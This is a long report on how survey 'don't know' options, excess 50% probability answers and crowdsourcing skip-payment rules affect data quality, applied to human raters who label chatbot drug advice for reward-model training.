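In a single survey, Sturgis and Smith asked each respondent about one of two British bills. A fifth to a quarter of respondents chose the middle option. Interviewers accepted "don't know" but didn't offer it, so some respondents may have chosen the middle option as a polite way to say they didn't know.

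The people who took a side didn't answer purely at random. Supporters of the British Monetary Control Bill outnumbered opponents by two to one, and Labour voters were more likely than other parties' voters to support the Agricultural Trade Bill. Sturgis and Smith suggest that Labour voters took it to be about aid and debt relief for poor countries. Smith explains the American answers similarly, saying that people who wanted to curb inflation supported the Monetary Control Act because they assumed that an act with that name would do so. The act actually dealt with bank regulation.

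Party names had a stronger effect. When the US online poll said that President Obama wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When it said that Republicans in Congress wanted to, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. A rater who knows nothing about a drug might likewise guess from its name, or from how confident the chatbot sounds. If guesses lean in one direction, they can make the worse answer win, as in the drug example.

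Sturgis and Smith also found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the invented bills. People who did well on a short political quiz were less likely to give one, though this result was clear for only one of the two bills. Interested people may feel they ought to have a view. If raters are similar, a developer can't assume that people enthusiastic about a subject will admit what they don't know about it.

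### The case against offering the option

The invented-law studies show that a "don't know" option can remove answers from people who have no real opinion. But since nobody had real opinions about those laws, the studies can't measure how many real opinions the option also removes. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) examined that loss using nine experiments in three household surveys. Each experiment compared people who were offered a "no opinion" option with people who weren't.

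They attributed many "no opinion" responses to satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out one's real one. For example, someone may have relevant beliefs about a tax but need to think for a minute to reach an overall view. Choosing "no opinion" is a respectable way to skip that effort.

People with less education chose the "don't know" option more often, as did people who put little effort into the interview. People also chose it more often late in the survey and when they answered in secret instead of aloud.

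Some of this evidence is ambiguous. People with less education may choose "no opinion" because they know less about the issue. Answering in secret might make people lazier, but it also makes ignorance less embarrassing to admit. The results for effort and question order are more direct evidence of satisficing, since asking a question later doesn't make people know less about its subject.

The team then compared the quality of answers with and without the option in two ways. They checked whether people gave the same answers when interviewed again. If leaving out the option makes people with no opinion guess, more answers should change. They also checked whether answers responded to a change in the question. For example, people with real views about a policy should support it less if its cost goes up, while people who guess at random would give the same mix of answers at any cost.

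Leaving out the "don't know" option did not make answers worse on either measure. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering it may not improve data quality and may prevent researchers from recording meaningful opinions. Many survey organisations have since followed their advice to leave it out.

Earlier research also suggests that non-answers contain useful information. The 1956 election survey coded "no opinion" separately from "not sure, it depends". Smith calculates that "no opinion" made up 60.5% of the responses that took no side, and "not sure, it depends" made up 34.2%. In a national survey about wind energy, interviewers judged that 45.2% of "don't know" responses came from people who were torn between the alternatives. These people might have had a good deal to report, but a single "don't know" category would group them with people who had never thought about the subject.

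### The 2024 reassessment

The household surveys used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the advice online with 4,810 Americans from Prolific, a site that pays people to join studies. They asked whether people supported or opposed eight policies, including an estate tax, a minimum wage, abortion rights and vaccine mandates. A random half could choose "don't know". The instructions told everyone they could skip questions.

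People without the "don't know" option left only 10 of 19,240 questions blank (0.05%). People with the option chose it or skipped the question 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15%). That rate was about 6% for the minimum wage and 38.5% for the estate tax. The survey later repeated three questions with the two formats swapped. One participant had answered "don't know" about the estate tax the first time and still didn't know, so they wrote in to complain that their second answer should be treated as "forced and therefore invalid."

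Elkjær and Wlezien wanted evidence to separate ignorance from satisficing. Both explanations predict more non-answers when a "don't know" option is present, especially from people who know little. But if the option removes guesses, the people who still answer should be more confident and less evenly split in their opinions.

As the first prediction held, average confidence was higher when the survey offered "don't know", by 0.2 standard deviations overall and 0.6 for the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien see no reason why satisficing would produce this. A defender of that theory could reply that weak opinions take more effort to work out, so people who hold them are both less confident and more tempted by "don't know".

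Across all eight issues, offering a "don't know" option moved the split of opinion away from 50–50 by an average of only 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). But the effect was larger among the 18% of participants who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics.

| Issue | Shift away from 50–50 among the least informed | p |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10 points | 0.019 |
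| Abortion | 7.2 points | 0.012 |
| Infrastructure bill | 5.6 points | 0.023 |
| Transgender military service | 5.0 points | 0.096 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 points | 0.21 |
| Capital gains tax, border security, vaccine mandates | No shift in the predicted direction | |

None of these results would be convincing alone, because testing eight issues gives eight chances of a false positive. A strict correction would require p to be below about 0.006. But three clear shifts in the predicted direction would be rare if the "don't know" option had no effect, and the best-informed participants' answers hardly changed on the five issues with shifts. Together, the results are reasonable evidence that some uninformed people guess when they can't say "don't know".

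The option can have a large effect, as it did on answers about the estate tax. Without it, the least informed participants split almost evenly on whether to keep the tax. With it, about 56% of the least informed chose "don't know", and only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. If the same proportion had answered at random when "don't know" wasn't offered, support for keeping the tax would have risen from 39% to about 45%. The observed rise was larger, but the difference between the observed and predicted rises is within sampling error.

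Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have chosen "don't know" answered at random when they didn't have the option, while the other 63% had a preference. The estimated share answering at random was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. These estimates assume that those with a preference would have split the same way as the people who answered when "don't know" was available, which nobody can check directly.

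The two studies' advice conflicts more than their results do. Suppose people with an opinion repeat their answer 90% of the time when interviewers ask again, and 15% of respondents would choose "don't know" if they could. If all of those 15% guessed, overall consistency would fall from 90% to 84%. If only 37% of them guessed, it would fall to 88%. A two-point drop is easy to miss, so Krosnick and colleagues could have found no loss of quality even if more than a third of the respondents who would have chosen "don't know" guessed instead.

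The studies also looked for harm in different places. Krosnick and colleagues measured the general quality of answers, whereas the clearest effects in the 2024 experiment were among people who knew little. Elkjær and Wlezien accept that on familiar issues the option mostly loses real opinions, and they recommend it mainly for unfamiliar ones. This seems right for opinion polls, although the 2024 experiment included only two or three issues that many people found difficult.

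Offering a "don't know" option also affects comparisons between groups. Without the option, guessing moved the least informed participants' answers closer to an even split. On abortion and the infrastructure bill, this changed whether the least or the best informed participants seemed more supportive. A reward model trained on forced choices could similarly learn that two groups of raters want different things when one group is only guessing more often.

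### "Neither" as a way to say "don't know"

Many forms have a middle option and no "don't know". *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) investigated what people mean when they choose the middle option. In 2008, interviewers asked each of 3,113 people in Britain about one of three topics: the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, or whether the benefits of genetically modified food outweigh the dangers. Each question had five possible answers, with a "neither" option in the middle, such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied".

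In a follow-up question, respondents who chose the middle answer could say that they had no opinion, that their opinion was "right in the middle", or that neither description fitted, in which case they explained in their own words. After classifying these explanations, the team found that 69% to 84% of the middle answers meant "no opinion", depending on the question, and only 13% to 26% were neutral.

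Recoding the "neither" answers that hid a "don't know" changes the results considerably. When asked about the European Commission, 30% of people chose "neither" and 29% said "don't know". After the follow-up, only about 5% of the whole sample were neutral and just over half had no opinion. In a statistical model of who approved of the Commission, men and people interested in politics seemed significantly more positive when every "neither" was treated as a midpoint, but not after the researchers removed the hidden "don't know" responses.

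The team repeated two of the questions, on the European Commission and genetically modified food, with a new sample of 2,084 people and offered half of them a "don't know" option. The option didn't reduce middle answers on either question. On the European Commission question, it raised "don't know" responses by 7 points, but the increase came entirely from people who would otherwise have taken a side, and the share of middle answers that meant "no opinion" stayed the same.

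Sturgis and colleagues think that people use "neither" to avoid embarrassment. Those who chose "neither" and later admitted they had no opinion tended to report more interest in politics or science than those who said "don't know" straight away, which fits the pattern for invented laws. However, people who had chosen "neither" to save effort could save more by agreeing in the follow-up question that they had no opinion, which could inflate the reported range of 69% to 84%. The team also deliberately chose obscure subjects, so the share would probably be lower for familiar ones.

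The label on the middle option also matters. Someone with no opinion can truthfully choose "I neither agree nor disagree", but "keep things as they are" is a position. Sturgis and colleagues note that when Schuman and Presser added middle options that stated a position, "don't know" responses fell by only about 2 points on average, a difference that could have been chance. A tie button labelled "both answers are equally good" makes a definite claim, so it should attract fewer people who don't know than one labelled "neutral" or "neither is better". This is a prediction from political surveys, and a developer would still need to test it on raters.

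### Guesses and false beliefs

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers have to infer guessing from confidence, consistency or the overall split of answers. Questions of fact allow a more direct comparison and are closer to the rater's choice between "I don't know whether this is harmful" and "I think it isn't".

Smith describes a Gallup poll from the 1970s that asked Americans whether the federal budget was balanced. About 25% said they didn't know, 8% said it was balanced, and the rest correctly said it wasn't. If the poll had forced everyone to choose, and the 25% had guessed and split evenly between the two answers, the share calling the budget balanced would have risen from 8% to 20.5%. About three in five of those wrong answers would have been guesses, but readers would have thought that a fifth of the public held a false belief.

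This assumes that people who say "don't know" really don't know. Some political scientists have argued that many of them are cautious people who know the answer but aren't sure enough to give it. If so, pressing them to answer should produce more correct answers than random guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time on a question with four options.

Luskin and Bullock (2011), in *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"*, tested whether people who say "don't know" actually know the answer, using two national surveys that discouraged some respondents from saying it. When people chose from a list, discouraging "don't know" produced many more correct answers, but lucky guessing would account for most of the increase. When people had to supply the answer themselves, which makes lucky guesses rare, the increase was real but small. Elkjær and Wlezien count this among several studies in which "don't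 know" mostly reflected a lack of knowledge.

The result supports offering "don't know" more strongly for questions of fact than for questions of opinion. Someone who thinks about a tax for another minute may work out what they want, but a rater who knows nothing about two drugs can't determine whether they interact by thinking harder.

A "don't know" option still doesn't show how many of the remaining wrong answers are firm beliefs. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, found that "don't know" rates are closely related to the confidence of the people who do answer. If many raters choose "don't know" on a type of question, a developer has reason to treat the other raters' answers with more caution. This works only if the form offers the option. When almost nobody skips, as in the online experiment, the skip rate doesn't reveal low confidence among those who answer,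 and Elkjær and Wlezien recommend asking people directly how sure they are.

Asking the same question twice is another way to separate guesses from beliefs. Suppose people with a firm false belief always give the wrong answer, and people who guess toss a new coin each time. Write *f* for the share with the false belief and *g* for the share who guess. Then

share wrong the first time = f + g/2

share wrong both times = f + g/4

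and therefore

f = 2 × (share wrong both times) − (share wrong the first time)

In the forced version of the budget question, 20.5% would be wrong the first time and 14.25% both times, which gives the correct 8%. This is Converse's black-and-white model again, and it has the same weakness because it detects only random guessing. If people guess wrong from a cue, such as a name that sounds dangerous, they will probably make the same guess twice, and the formula will count them as holding the false belief.

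People can also express opinions without knowing the relevant facts. Smith reports a 1956 study in the Champaign-Urbana area of Illinois in which 14% to 47% of people who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the issue, as did 62% to 83% of those who didn't know a basic fact about it. Some of these opinions may have been reasonable. As Smith points out, someone who opposes any minimum wage can oppose an increase without knowing the current rate. Similarly, a rater who knows nothing about a drug can object to a chatbot telling a patient to ignore their doctor's advice about it. Screening raters with a quiz on the subject would therefore exclude some who could answer the question well.

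### From survey respondents to paid raters

Unlike these survey respondents, paid raters have a concrete text to read, and may have instructions, examples and time to look things up. Many rating questions, such as whether an answer is polite or follows the user's request, need no outside knowledge. Researchers often chose the survey topics for their obscurity, so the rates of non-attitudes in these studies would be poor estimates for an average rating task. They are more relevant when general raters are asked about medicine, law or computer code.

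The finding about skips probably applies best to AI feedback, because the participants in the 2024 experiment, like many raters, were paid to answer questions on a screen. They almost never skipped a question, though they were allowed to. A low skip rate on a form without a "don't know" option therefore doesn't show that raters knew the answers.

Satisficing may be a bigger risk with raters than with survey respondents. Someone who judges hundreds of texts has more time to get tired than someone in a single interview, and Krosnick and colleagues found that "no opinion" became more attractive as the survey went on. If raters earn the same for each response, they can earn more per hour by pressing "don't know" on difficult texts. But raters who fear that a manager will count non-answers against them have the opposite incentive. Household respondents had neither incentive, so we can't predict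 from these experiments which would be stronger.

The small average effect in the 2024 experiment is less reassuring for AI training than for polling. A pollster who wants the national split on a familiar issue can tolerate an error of 1 point, but a reward model has to score answers on many separate subjects. On some of them, most raters may know as little as the least informed participants knew about the estate tax, and good data on one subject, such as politeness, can't correct the scores on another, such as drug advice.

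A voter who knows little about the estate tax can still vote, so a forced answer may also help pollsters predict what the public would do. This reason for keeping uninformed opinions doesn't apply to questions about drug safety.

Concrete texts allow a better experiment than was possible in any of these surveys. A developer could offer "don't know" to a random half of the raters and ask specialists to judge the same texts. If the option mainly removes guesses, the remaining ratings should agree with the specialists more often. If it mainly removes judgements that raters could have made with more effort, agreement should stay about the same while the number of usable ratings falls.

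## Follow-up studies of what people mean by "50%"

Developers could also ask raters for a percentage, so that a rater who thinks harm is unlikely could say 10% and nobody would have to guess what a "no" meant. But when survey researchers ask the public for probabilities, many people who have no idea answer "50". Since the 1990s, researchers have tried several ways to distinguish these answers from real estimates of 50%.

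### Where the extra 50s come from

*Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and De Bruin, 1999) examined surveys that asked people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The answers had a "blip" at 50, which is odd if people were reporting beliefs about rare events. The blip appeared when people had to supply a number themselves and vanished when they saw a scale marked with the possible answers. Fischhoff and De Bruin concluded that an open question leads some people to say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) recounts that people who thought aloud while answering open questions often used the phrase this way.

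The Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a US survey of older people, has the same excess of 50% answers. In 2002, interviewers asked people aged 85 to 89 the chance that they would live to 100. Few people of that age do, but Hudomiet and Willis report that 16% of the answers were 50%.

Rounding is another possible explanation. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, found that about half of HRS respondents give finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Someone who does this might distinguish 2% from 5% but call anything between 40% and 60% "50". This could explain many 50s on questions where people often hold beliefs near the middle of the scale. It can't easily explain a blip at 50 for rare events, because even someone who only ever says 0, 50 or 100 would round a belief of 2% to 0.

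### How "no idea" makes a rare harm look common

Suppose 100 raters estimate the chance that some drug advice would harm a patient. Eighty-five of them know the subject and say 2%, while 15 have no idea and say 50%. The average is

(85 × 2 + 15 × 50) / 100 = 9.2%

This is more than four times the informed estimate. If a share *s* of raters say 50 and the rest say *p*, the average is too high by *s* × (50 − *p*) percentage points. If the informed estimate were 40%, the same 15 raters would raise the average to 41.5%, which hardly matters.

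They also hide differences between rare harms. Advice with a 0.1% chance of harm would average 7.6%, against 9.2% for the advice with a 2% chance, although the risks differ twentyfold. They can also reverse the order of two risks. If other advice had a 5% chance of harm but concerned a familiar drug, so that only 3 raters in 100 had no idea, it would average 6.4%. A reward model trained on these averages would score the advice with the 2% risk as more dangerous.

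When a rater who doesn't know says "50", the effect is the same as coding "don't know" as half, except that the rater does the coding before the developer sees the data. The median would be right for both pieces of advice as long as fewer than half of the raters said 50, but cross-entropy training fits the average.

Some forms instruct people to answer 50% when they don't know. *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons* uses a quiz of 50 general-knowledge statements, with instructions to click 50% if you have no idea whether a statement is true. This is reasonable if about half of the statements are true, but on a form about rare harms it would inflate every average. Kiviniemi, Ellis and colleagues, in *‘Don’t know’ responding and estimates of perceived risk*, found that leaving out a "don't know" option systematically biased people's estimates of their own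 health risks.

### Asking people what they meant

The most direct way to check what people mean by "50%" is to ask them. HRS's *Section P* (2020), the expectations part of the questionnaire, includes a follow-up question for people who give a 50% chance of living to 75. Interviewers ask whether they think dying before 75 and living to 75 or beyond are about equally likely, or whether they are "just unsure about the chances". Hudomiet and Willis report that about two-thirds say they are just unsure. If 15% of people answer 50% to a question, about 10% of all its answers would then mean "just unsure".

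Someone who believes the chance is between 40% and 60% could also honestly choose "unsure", so the two-thirds figure may overstate how many of these people had no idea.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chance of living or dying in the next ten years. They then asked people who gave other answers, as well as those who said 50, whether the number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50 than after any other number. Those with less education or weaker number skills used 50 more often, and their greater tendency to say "don't know" statistically accounted for this.

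The team then compared the estimates with facts about each person. A well-founded estimate of the chance of dying should rise with age, illness and visits to specialists. Estimates that people explained as "don't know" had weaker correlations with all three. This is better evidence that they didn't know than their explanations alone, because people who said "don't know" only to be modest should have given estimates as good as everyone else's.

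Learning about a topic also seems to make people answer 50 less often. A team that included Lipkus, of Duke University, analysed the answers of 316 men who judged risks related to prostate cancer screening before and after learning about the screening. Afterwards the men knew more, judged the risks more accurately and answered 50 less often. They also said "don't know" less often on a separate knowledge test. Because the study only compared answers before and after, some of the change could come from answering the questions a second time.

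### Ignorance behind other numbers

If ignorance always appeared as 50, developers could follow up only those answers. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) tested whether it does by looking for contradictions in people's answers, without asking them what they meant. The paper used a US survey, conducted between 1999 and 2001, that asked people to imagine investing $1,000 in a mutual fund and to give the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth in a year. The survey then asked for the chance that the investment would be worth more than various amounts.

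Someone who thinks an investment could fall to $600 at worst should be nearly certain that it will be worth more than $500. If they put the chance at 50%, they can't be using the same beliefs for both questions. Gouret classed an answer as uninformative when the contradiction was severe, and made few assumptions about what people believed. At least 65% of the 50s were uninformative. But 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers, and most of the others were also round numbers, such as 20 or 85.

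Researchers commonly use the follow-up question to exclude answers. Gouret describes an analysis of HRS stock-market expectations that excluded people who answered 50 and then said they were unsure. If the earlier survey is a fair guide, this leaves at least three in ten of the uninformative answers in the data. Some of these may reflect satisficing rather than ignorance.

Other evidence also suggests that an answer of 50% alone is a poor sign that someone doesn't know. Hudomiet and Willis describe a survey that asked people what range of probabilities they had in mind when they answered. About half said their answer was exact, and the others gave ranges averaging 18 percentage points. People who answered 50% did not give clearly wider ranges than people who chose other round numbers.

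A 50 can also mean "average". In an online experiment about COVID-19 antibody tests, *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, people described their future risk of infection in words and then on a sliding scale from 0% to 100%. Those who chose "average risk" gave a median of 50%. Some of them may have taken the middle of the scale to mean the same risk as everyone else.

### Replacing the open question with a scale

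If open questions cause the extra 50s, a visible scale should remove them. Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested this in the 2018 study with 5,366 people from a representative online panel in the Netherlands. They answered 18 questions about death, flu, heart disease and the next day's weather. A random third of the participants typed a number, and another third clicked on a line from 0% to 100%. The rest clicked on the same line and could then refine their answer in a box that magnified the area around the click.

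| Answer | Typed number | Linear scale, as recorded | Linear scale, rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| 0 | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Any of the three | 31% | 5% | 15% |

After rounding, the scale reduced 50s by only 4 percentage points. Without rounding, it appears to remove most of them, because it recorded clicks to two decimal places and a click at 49.7 did not count as 50. Even the 4-point drop may overstate the change, since someone aiming for the middle of a line can easily land on 48. The magnifier gave a similar result for 50s, with 8% after rounding. In the COVID-19 experiment, 50% was still the most common answer on the sliding scale, chosen by one person in ten.

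A fall in 50s also doesn't show that people have begun to report real beliefs. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) presents two methods for correcting data from open questions. Each estimates how many people would have said 50 on a numeric scale and redistributes the excess 50s. Comparing the two formats suggested that people who say "fifty-fifty" to an open question are likely to use any number from 0 to 100 on a scale.

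If raters with no idea spread their answers evenly across the scale, their average is still 50. In the drug example, the 15 raters with no idea would still raise the overall average from 2% to 9.2%, but the developer could no longer pick them out. With a blip at 50, the developer can at least see that something is wrong.

The Dutch averages fit this concern. On all eight questions where the typed answers averaged below 20%, the average was 2 to 4 points higher on the linear scale. For getting heart disease within five years, it was 14.5% with typed answers and 17.6% on the scale. These averages should have fallen if people who had typed 50 for a rare event gave a realistic low number on the scale instead. The scale also reduced the number of zeros, which probably explains part of the rise.

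To see whether the new answers were any better, Bruine de Bruin and Carman compared them with people's health and behaviour.

| Stated probability and what it should track | Typed number | Linear scale | Magnifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying within ten years; age | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Dying within ten years; serious health problem | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Flu without a flu shot; getting a shot in the next four months | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
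| Heart disease without aspirin; already taking aspirin | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Most correlations did not differ significantly between formats, and where they did, the visual scales did better than typed answers. The team reasonably concluded from the overall results that the scales did not add noise. But the comparison is a weak test of whether people who didn't know the answer chose random points on the line instead of 50. If 4% of participants had done so, the correlation of 0.43 with age would have fallen only to about 0.42, too little for a study of this size to detect.

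Half of the Dutch participants also explained some of their answers. On average, people with weaker number skills chose "no one can know the chances" for 64% of the answers they explained, compared with 51% for people with stronger skills. These shares are much larger than the share of 50s in any format. Someone can believe that nobody knows their chance of catching flu and still make a sensible estimate, so not all of these answers were uninformative. But a developer who saw only the numbers would not know how many raters doubted their own estimates.

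### A model of who says 50

Hudomiet and Willis model mathematically the idea that a round answer can signal ignorance. They represent each person's belief as a curve over the possible probabilities, like the Beta distributions used earlier to show weight of evidence. The simplest assumption is that people report the mean of this curve. In the modal-response model, people instead report the curve's peak, its most likely value, and say 50 when it has no single peak.

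For a belief Beta(*y*, *n*), the answer is

- (*y* − 1) / (*y* + *n* − 2), perhaps rounded, if *y* and *n* are both above 1
- 0 if *y* is below 1 and *n* is above 1
- 100% if *y* is above 1 and *n* is below 1
- 50% if both are below 1

Hudomiet and Willis count evidence from a flat starting belief, Beta(1, 1), so Beta(2, 18) describes the belief of someone who has seen one harmful case and 17 harmless ones. The formula gives 1/18, the share of harmful cases. They argue that people answering quickly are more likely to use this share than to calculate a mean.

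| Belief about harm | Mean | Answer under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 6% |
| Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 10% | 0% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 50% |

All three people would say 10% if they reported the mean. The best-informed one says 6%. The second has so little evidence that their curve peaks at 0%, so they answer 0%, which looks like certainty that the advice is safe. The third has even less evidence, and their curve peaks at both 0% and 100%. The model therefore predicts that ignorance produces answers of 0% and 100% as well as 50%. In the HRS's 1998 round, 52% of answers to probability questions were 0 or 100.

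A U-shaped belief can also be well founded. Someone who may have inherited a fatal disease could reasonably think their chance of reaching 80 is either very low or very high. Hudomiet and Willis consider such cases too rare to explain how many people answer 50%.

They fitted the model to the survival answers that 13,038 people gave in 2002 and compared its predictions with who was alive in 2010. The model was more accurate for low-probability events than one in which people report the mean, and it reproduced the clusters of answers at 0, 50 and 100, which the other model could not. In its estimates, women, smokers and people with less education had less certain beliefs, and a recent decline in health made people less certain.

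These estimates of certainty depend on the model's assumptions about round answers being correct. Each person gave only one survival probability, so the model infers how certain a group is mainly from how often its members say 0, 50 or 100. If one group rounds more than another out of habit, the model will underestimate how certain that group is.

*Methodological Aspects of Subjective Life Expectancy* (2016), an analysis of data from the Health and Retirement Study, found that nearly half of respondents chose 0, 50 or 100 when asked about their life expectancy. The favoured number was 50 among White respondents, 100 among Black respondents and 0 among Hispanic respondents interviewed in Spanish. A developer who treated only an answer of 50 as a possible sign of ignorance could therefore miss ignorance in some groups of raters.

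### People who said "I don't know"

Some people give no number at all. In the same analysis, *Methodological Aspects of Subjective Life Expectancy*, people who said "I don't know" about their life expectancy later died at higher rates than people who gave an answer. Hispanic respondents interviewed in Spanish said "I don't know" significantly more often than any other group.

The people who didn't answer would probably have given lower chances of survival than those who did. If so, this is a case of informative non-response, and dropping them would make the sample look more optimistic than the population. Coding them as 50 could also be wrong, especially for very old people, whose real chance of reaching the target age is far below one half.

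The deaths alone don't prove that the missing answers would have been lower, because some of these people may not have known how ill they were. Poor health might also make any difficult question harder to answer. If so, an analyst could correct much of the bias by comparing people of similar age and health, both of which the HRS records.

Even the count of non-answers can mislead. Under the HRS rules for 2020, interviewers skip the remaining probability questions for anyone who says "don't know" or refuses on the first three. For many people, those first questions are about house prices, inheritances or jobs, so those who don't answer them are never asked about survival. An analyst who counted their missing survival answers as "don't know" would overstate how many people gave that answer.

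## Crowdsourcing studies of skip and "unsure" options

Survey respondents usually lose nothing by saying "don't know", but paid raters may lose income, depending on how the developer pays them. Researchers have studied this problem in crowdsourcing, where a developer splits a large labelling job among many online workers. Some have designed payment schemes that make an honest skip worthwhile, and others have tried to learn from the skips.

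### Why paid raters guess

Suppose a developer asks raters yes-or-no questions about drug advice and pays one cent for each answer that matches a pharmacist's, and nothing for a wrong answer or a skip. A rater who is 90% sure of "no" expects to earn 0.9 cents by answering. A rater with no idea expects 0.5 cents by guessing. Both amounts are more than zero, so neither rater has a financial reason to skip.

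Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, point out that typical crowdsourcing jobs simply pay workers for the amount they complete, which encourages them to answer questions they aren't sure about. Their alternative uses a few "gold standard" questions, whose answers the developer already knows. Workers can't tell which questions these are, so they have to treat every question as if it might count. The developer chooses a confidence threshold *T*, and each gold question then changes the worker's bonus:

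- a correct answer multiplies it by 1/*T*
- a skip leaves it unchanged
- a wrong answer sets it to zero

A worker who is right with probability *p* can expect an answer to multiply the bonus by

p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

Answering raises a worker's expected bonus only when their confidence, *p*, exceeds the threshold, *T*. With a threshold of one half and three gold questions, for example, the bonus could start at 10 cents and double with each correct answer, up to 80 cents.

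An additive rule can set the same threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a skip 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, then answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 2 points gives a threshold of two thirds. Crowdsourcing platforms generally don't allow fines, but the developer can add *c* to every outcome and divide by 1 + *c*, so that a correct answer earns 1, a skip earns the threshold *T* and a wrong answer earns nothing.

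| Confidence in the best answer | One cent per correct answer | Multiplicative rule, T = 2/3 | Additive rule, c = 2 | Best choice under the last two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.90 | × 1.35 | +0.7 | Answer |
| 67% | +0.67 | × 1.00 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | +0.60 | × 0.90 | −0.2 | Skip |
| 50% | +0.50 | × 0.75 | −0.5 | Skip |

These rules give a skip a definite meaning. On a yes/no question with a threshold of two thirds, raters skip when they put the chance of harm between one third and two thirds. If a developer codes a skip as 50%, that value is within 17 percentage points of the rater's estimate. The skip still doesn't show whether the rater has good evidence for "about 50%" or no idea.

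### Why a single mistake costs the whole bonus

Shah and Zhou prove that the seemingly harsh penalty of losing everything for one error follows from a much milder condition, "no free lunch", under which workers get the minimum payment if every gold question they attempted is wrong. Their multiplicative rule is the only one that meets this condition and also makes it best for workers to answer above the threshold and skip below it.

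Two gold questions are enough to see why. A worker whose confidence is exactly *T* must expect the same pay from answering as from skipping, whatever happened on the other question:

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Suppose the worker got the first question wrong and skipped the second. The only attempted answer is wrong, so the bonus is zero and the right-hand side of the equation is zero. Bonuses can't be negative, so both terms on the left must also be zero. A worker who gets the first question wrong therefore earns no bonus even if the second answer is right. Because "pay if wrong" is zero, a correct answer must pay 1/*T* times as much as a skip to satisfy the equation.

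The additive rule breaks the condition because someone who gets one question wrong and skips the rest still collects *T* for each skip. It also pays more to people who make no effort. One of Shah and Zhou's tasks asked workers to recognise the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs, with three gold questions and a threshold of two thirds. The table compares expected bonuses in cents, with the additive rule scaled to the same maximum.

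| Worker | 5 cents per correct answer | Additive rule | Multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets everything right | 15 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Skips everything | No skip option | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Guesses everything | 7.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

Shah and Zhou prove that a developer who can't fine workers for errors has to pay the 5.9 cents to someone who skips every question. If skipping everything earned only the minimum, a worker whose confidence was below the threshold on every question would do better to guess than to skip honestly, since a guess might be right.

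### Tests on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested their rule in 2013 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs. They ran nine tasks, including naming dog breeds, sorting flags by continent, and typing out blurry text or short audio clips. In each task, 35 workers had no skip option and earned a fixed amount for each gold question they answered correctly. Another 35 could say "I'm not sure" and were paid by the multiplicative rule. A third group also reported how confident they were.

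Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the average payment was similar or lower in most tasks. Some of the drop in errors is automatic, because people skip the questions they would have got wrong. A fairer test is whether the combined labels improve even though there are fewer of them. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers. These votes usually had fewer errors when workers could skip, and in many cases the error rate fell by half or more.

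The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new pay rule, because workers paid under it also had a new button and instructions to use it when unsure. The button might have helped under ordinary pay too. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and say that people won't fully understand a pay rule after only a few minutes with it. They don't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to make much difference, which suggests that workers weren't calculating exact thresholds.

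The workers who reported confidence could choose "absolutely sure", "moderately sure" or "I don't know". In the bridge task, a correct "moderately sure" answer multiplied the bonus by 1.4 and a wrong one halved it, while "absolutely sure" answers followed the original rule. Workers therefore did best to choose "I don't know" below 56% confidence, "moderately sure" from 56% to 83%, and "absolutely sure" above that. As expected, the more confident answers were more often correct. Under this format, a rater who is 60% sure that advice is harmless would do best to record a weak "probably not", whereas under the plain skip rule the same rater would do best to skip.

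### What a pay rule can't detect

Both rules depend on how sure raters feel, whether or not their confidence is justified. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which raters' confidence scores were usually reliable, but also evidence that unskilled raters overestimate their ability. Shah and Zhou simulated workers whose confidence was wrong by random amounts, typically about 10 percentage points, and skipping still helped. Random errors are less of a problem than consistent overconfidence, which would lead the least knowledgeable raters to keep answering.

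A confident "no" can also come from a rater who knows nothing about the drugs. If a rater believes that 90% of chatbot advice is harmless, answering "no" every time multiplies the expected bonus by 1.35 per gold question. The pay rule therefore rewards the low-weight "probably not" described at the start of this report. A developer could choose gold questions so that half involve harmful advice, and tell the raters so. A rater relying only on the overall rate would be 50% sure and should skip.

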